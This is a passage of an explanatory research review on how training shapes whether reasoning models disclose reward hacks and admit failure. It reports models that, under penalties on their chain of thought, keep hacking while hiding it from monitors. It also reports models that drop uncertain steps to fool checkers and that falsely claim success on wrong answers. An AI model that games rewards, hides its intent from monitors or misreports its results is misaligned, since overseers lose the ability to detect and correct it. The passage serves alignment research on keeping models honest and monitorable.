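At the start, about 11 of every 100 hacks were silent. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there would be 126 by the end, and about 46 of those would be silent, roughly four times as many as before. Someone who judged the training by the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

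In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small, though, and not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect may be different in larger runs.

OpenAI had warned of this a year and a half earlier. Its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehavior and made it hide its intent. The company recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, and suggested that developers who want to show users a cleaner version could have a separate model summarize the reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes a similar policy from Google, which avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning.

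Teaching a model to mention its shortcuts seems to work better than penalizing the mentions. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced it. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. Afterward, 6% of its responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88% without the first stage. The model mentioned the influence of hints 94% of the time. The training made hacks easier to detect, but a developer would still have to stop the model from following the hints.

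A model can escape a penalty on admissions by leaving them out and changing nothing else. None of this is an argument against rewarding sound steps, because that reward depends on whether each conclusion follows from what comes before it. Leaving out a necessary step should therefore lower the reward.

In practice, that depends on the checker. The models that Sun and colleagues tested often overlooked missing steps, and one of Ding's models learned to leave out steps it was unsure of. Training with a checker that overlooks missing steps could lead a model to hide bad reasoning, much as Google's penalty led one to hide shortcuts. Developers can guard against this by counting missing steps as errors and by testing the trained model with a checker that was not used to train it.

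### Whether a model still admits failure after more training

A correction can also disappear when the developer trains the model again for another purpose. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford and Anthropic, studies this loss in one useful habit, admitting that an attempt has failed. This is a different Feng group from the one that put false equations into math questions. The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once.

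In most of the experiments, the models first learned from demonstrations to admit failure. The team then trained them with GRPO, rewarding only success at the task, and repeated the training many times with small differences. The table shows the range of results after 300 steps.

| Model | What differed between runs | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Random choices, such as the order of the problems | 20 | 25.7% to 90.3% | 34.0% to 49.0% |
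| OLMo-2-1B | Random choices | 20 | 7.2% to 90.3% | 37.5% to 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Only how the computer rounded its sums | 6 | 18.6% to 84.8% | 32.7% to 46.3% |

The finished models would have looked much alike to a developer who compared only the problems they solved. When a model's output didn't acknowledge a failure, it either ended without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. In the 20 Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, false claims of success made up between 9% and 28% of failures.

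The average rate of admission across those 20 runs fell from 67.7% to 62.8%, but half of the runs ended above the starting rate, so the training did not steadily weaken the habit. The danger is that a developer can't predict the result of a given run, even from its midpoint. In the most extreme case, ten continuations of the same half-trained model ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%.

These models are small. In larger ones, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, admissions still varied a lot, but so did success at the task, which makes the contrast less clear. The results also can't show whether a silent model failed to detect its error or detected it without reporting it.

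Feng and colleagues think the cause is that the reward left the habit unspecified. They tested this with a phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question." When no rule governed its use, its frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A corrected way of reasoning could drift as the phrase did without a rule if later training rewards only final answers, although the study didn't test that.

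One remedy penalizes the model for drifting from its starting behavior, but only on failed attempts in the proper format. The penalty made admissions much more consistent from run to run. With it, the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved fewer problems, while the 7-billion-parameter models solved slightly more.
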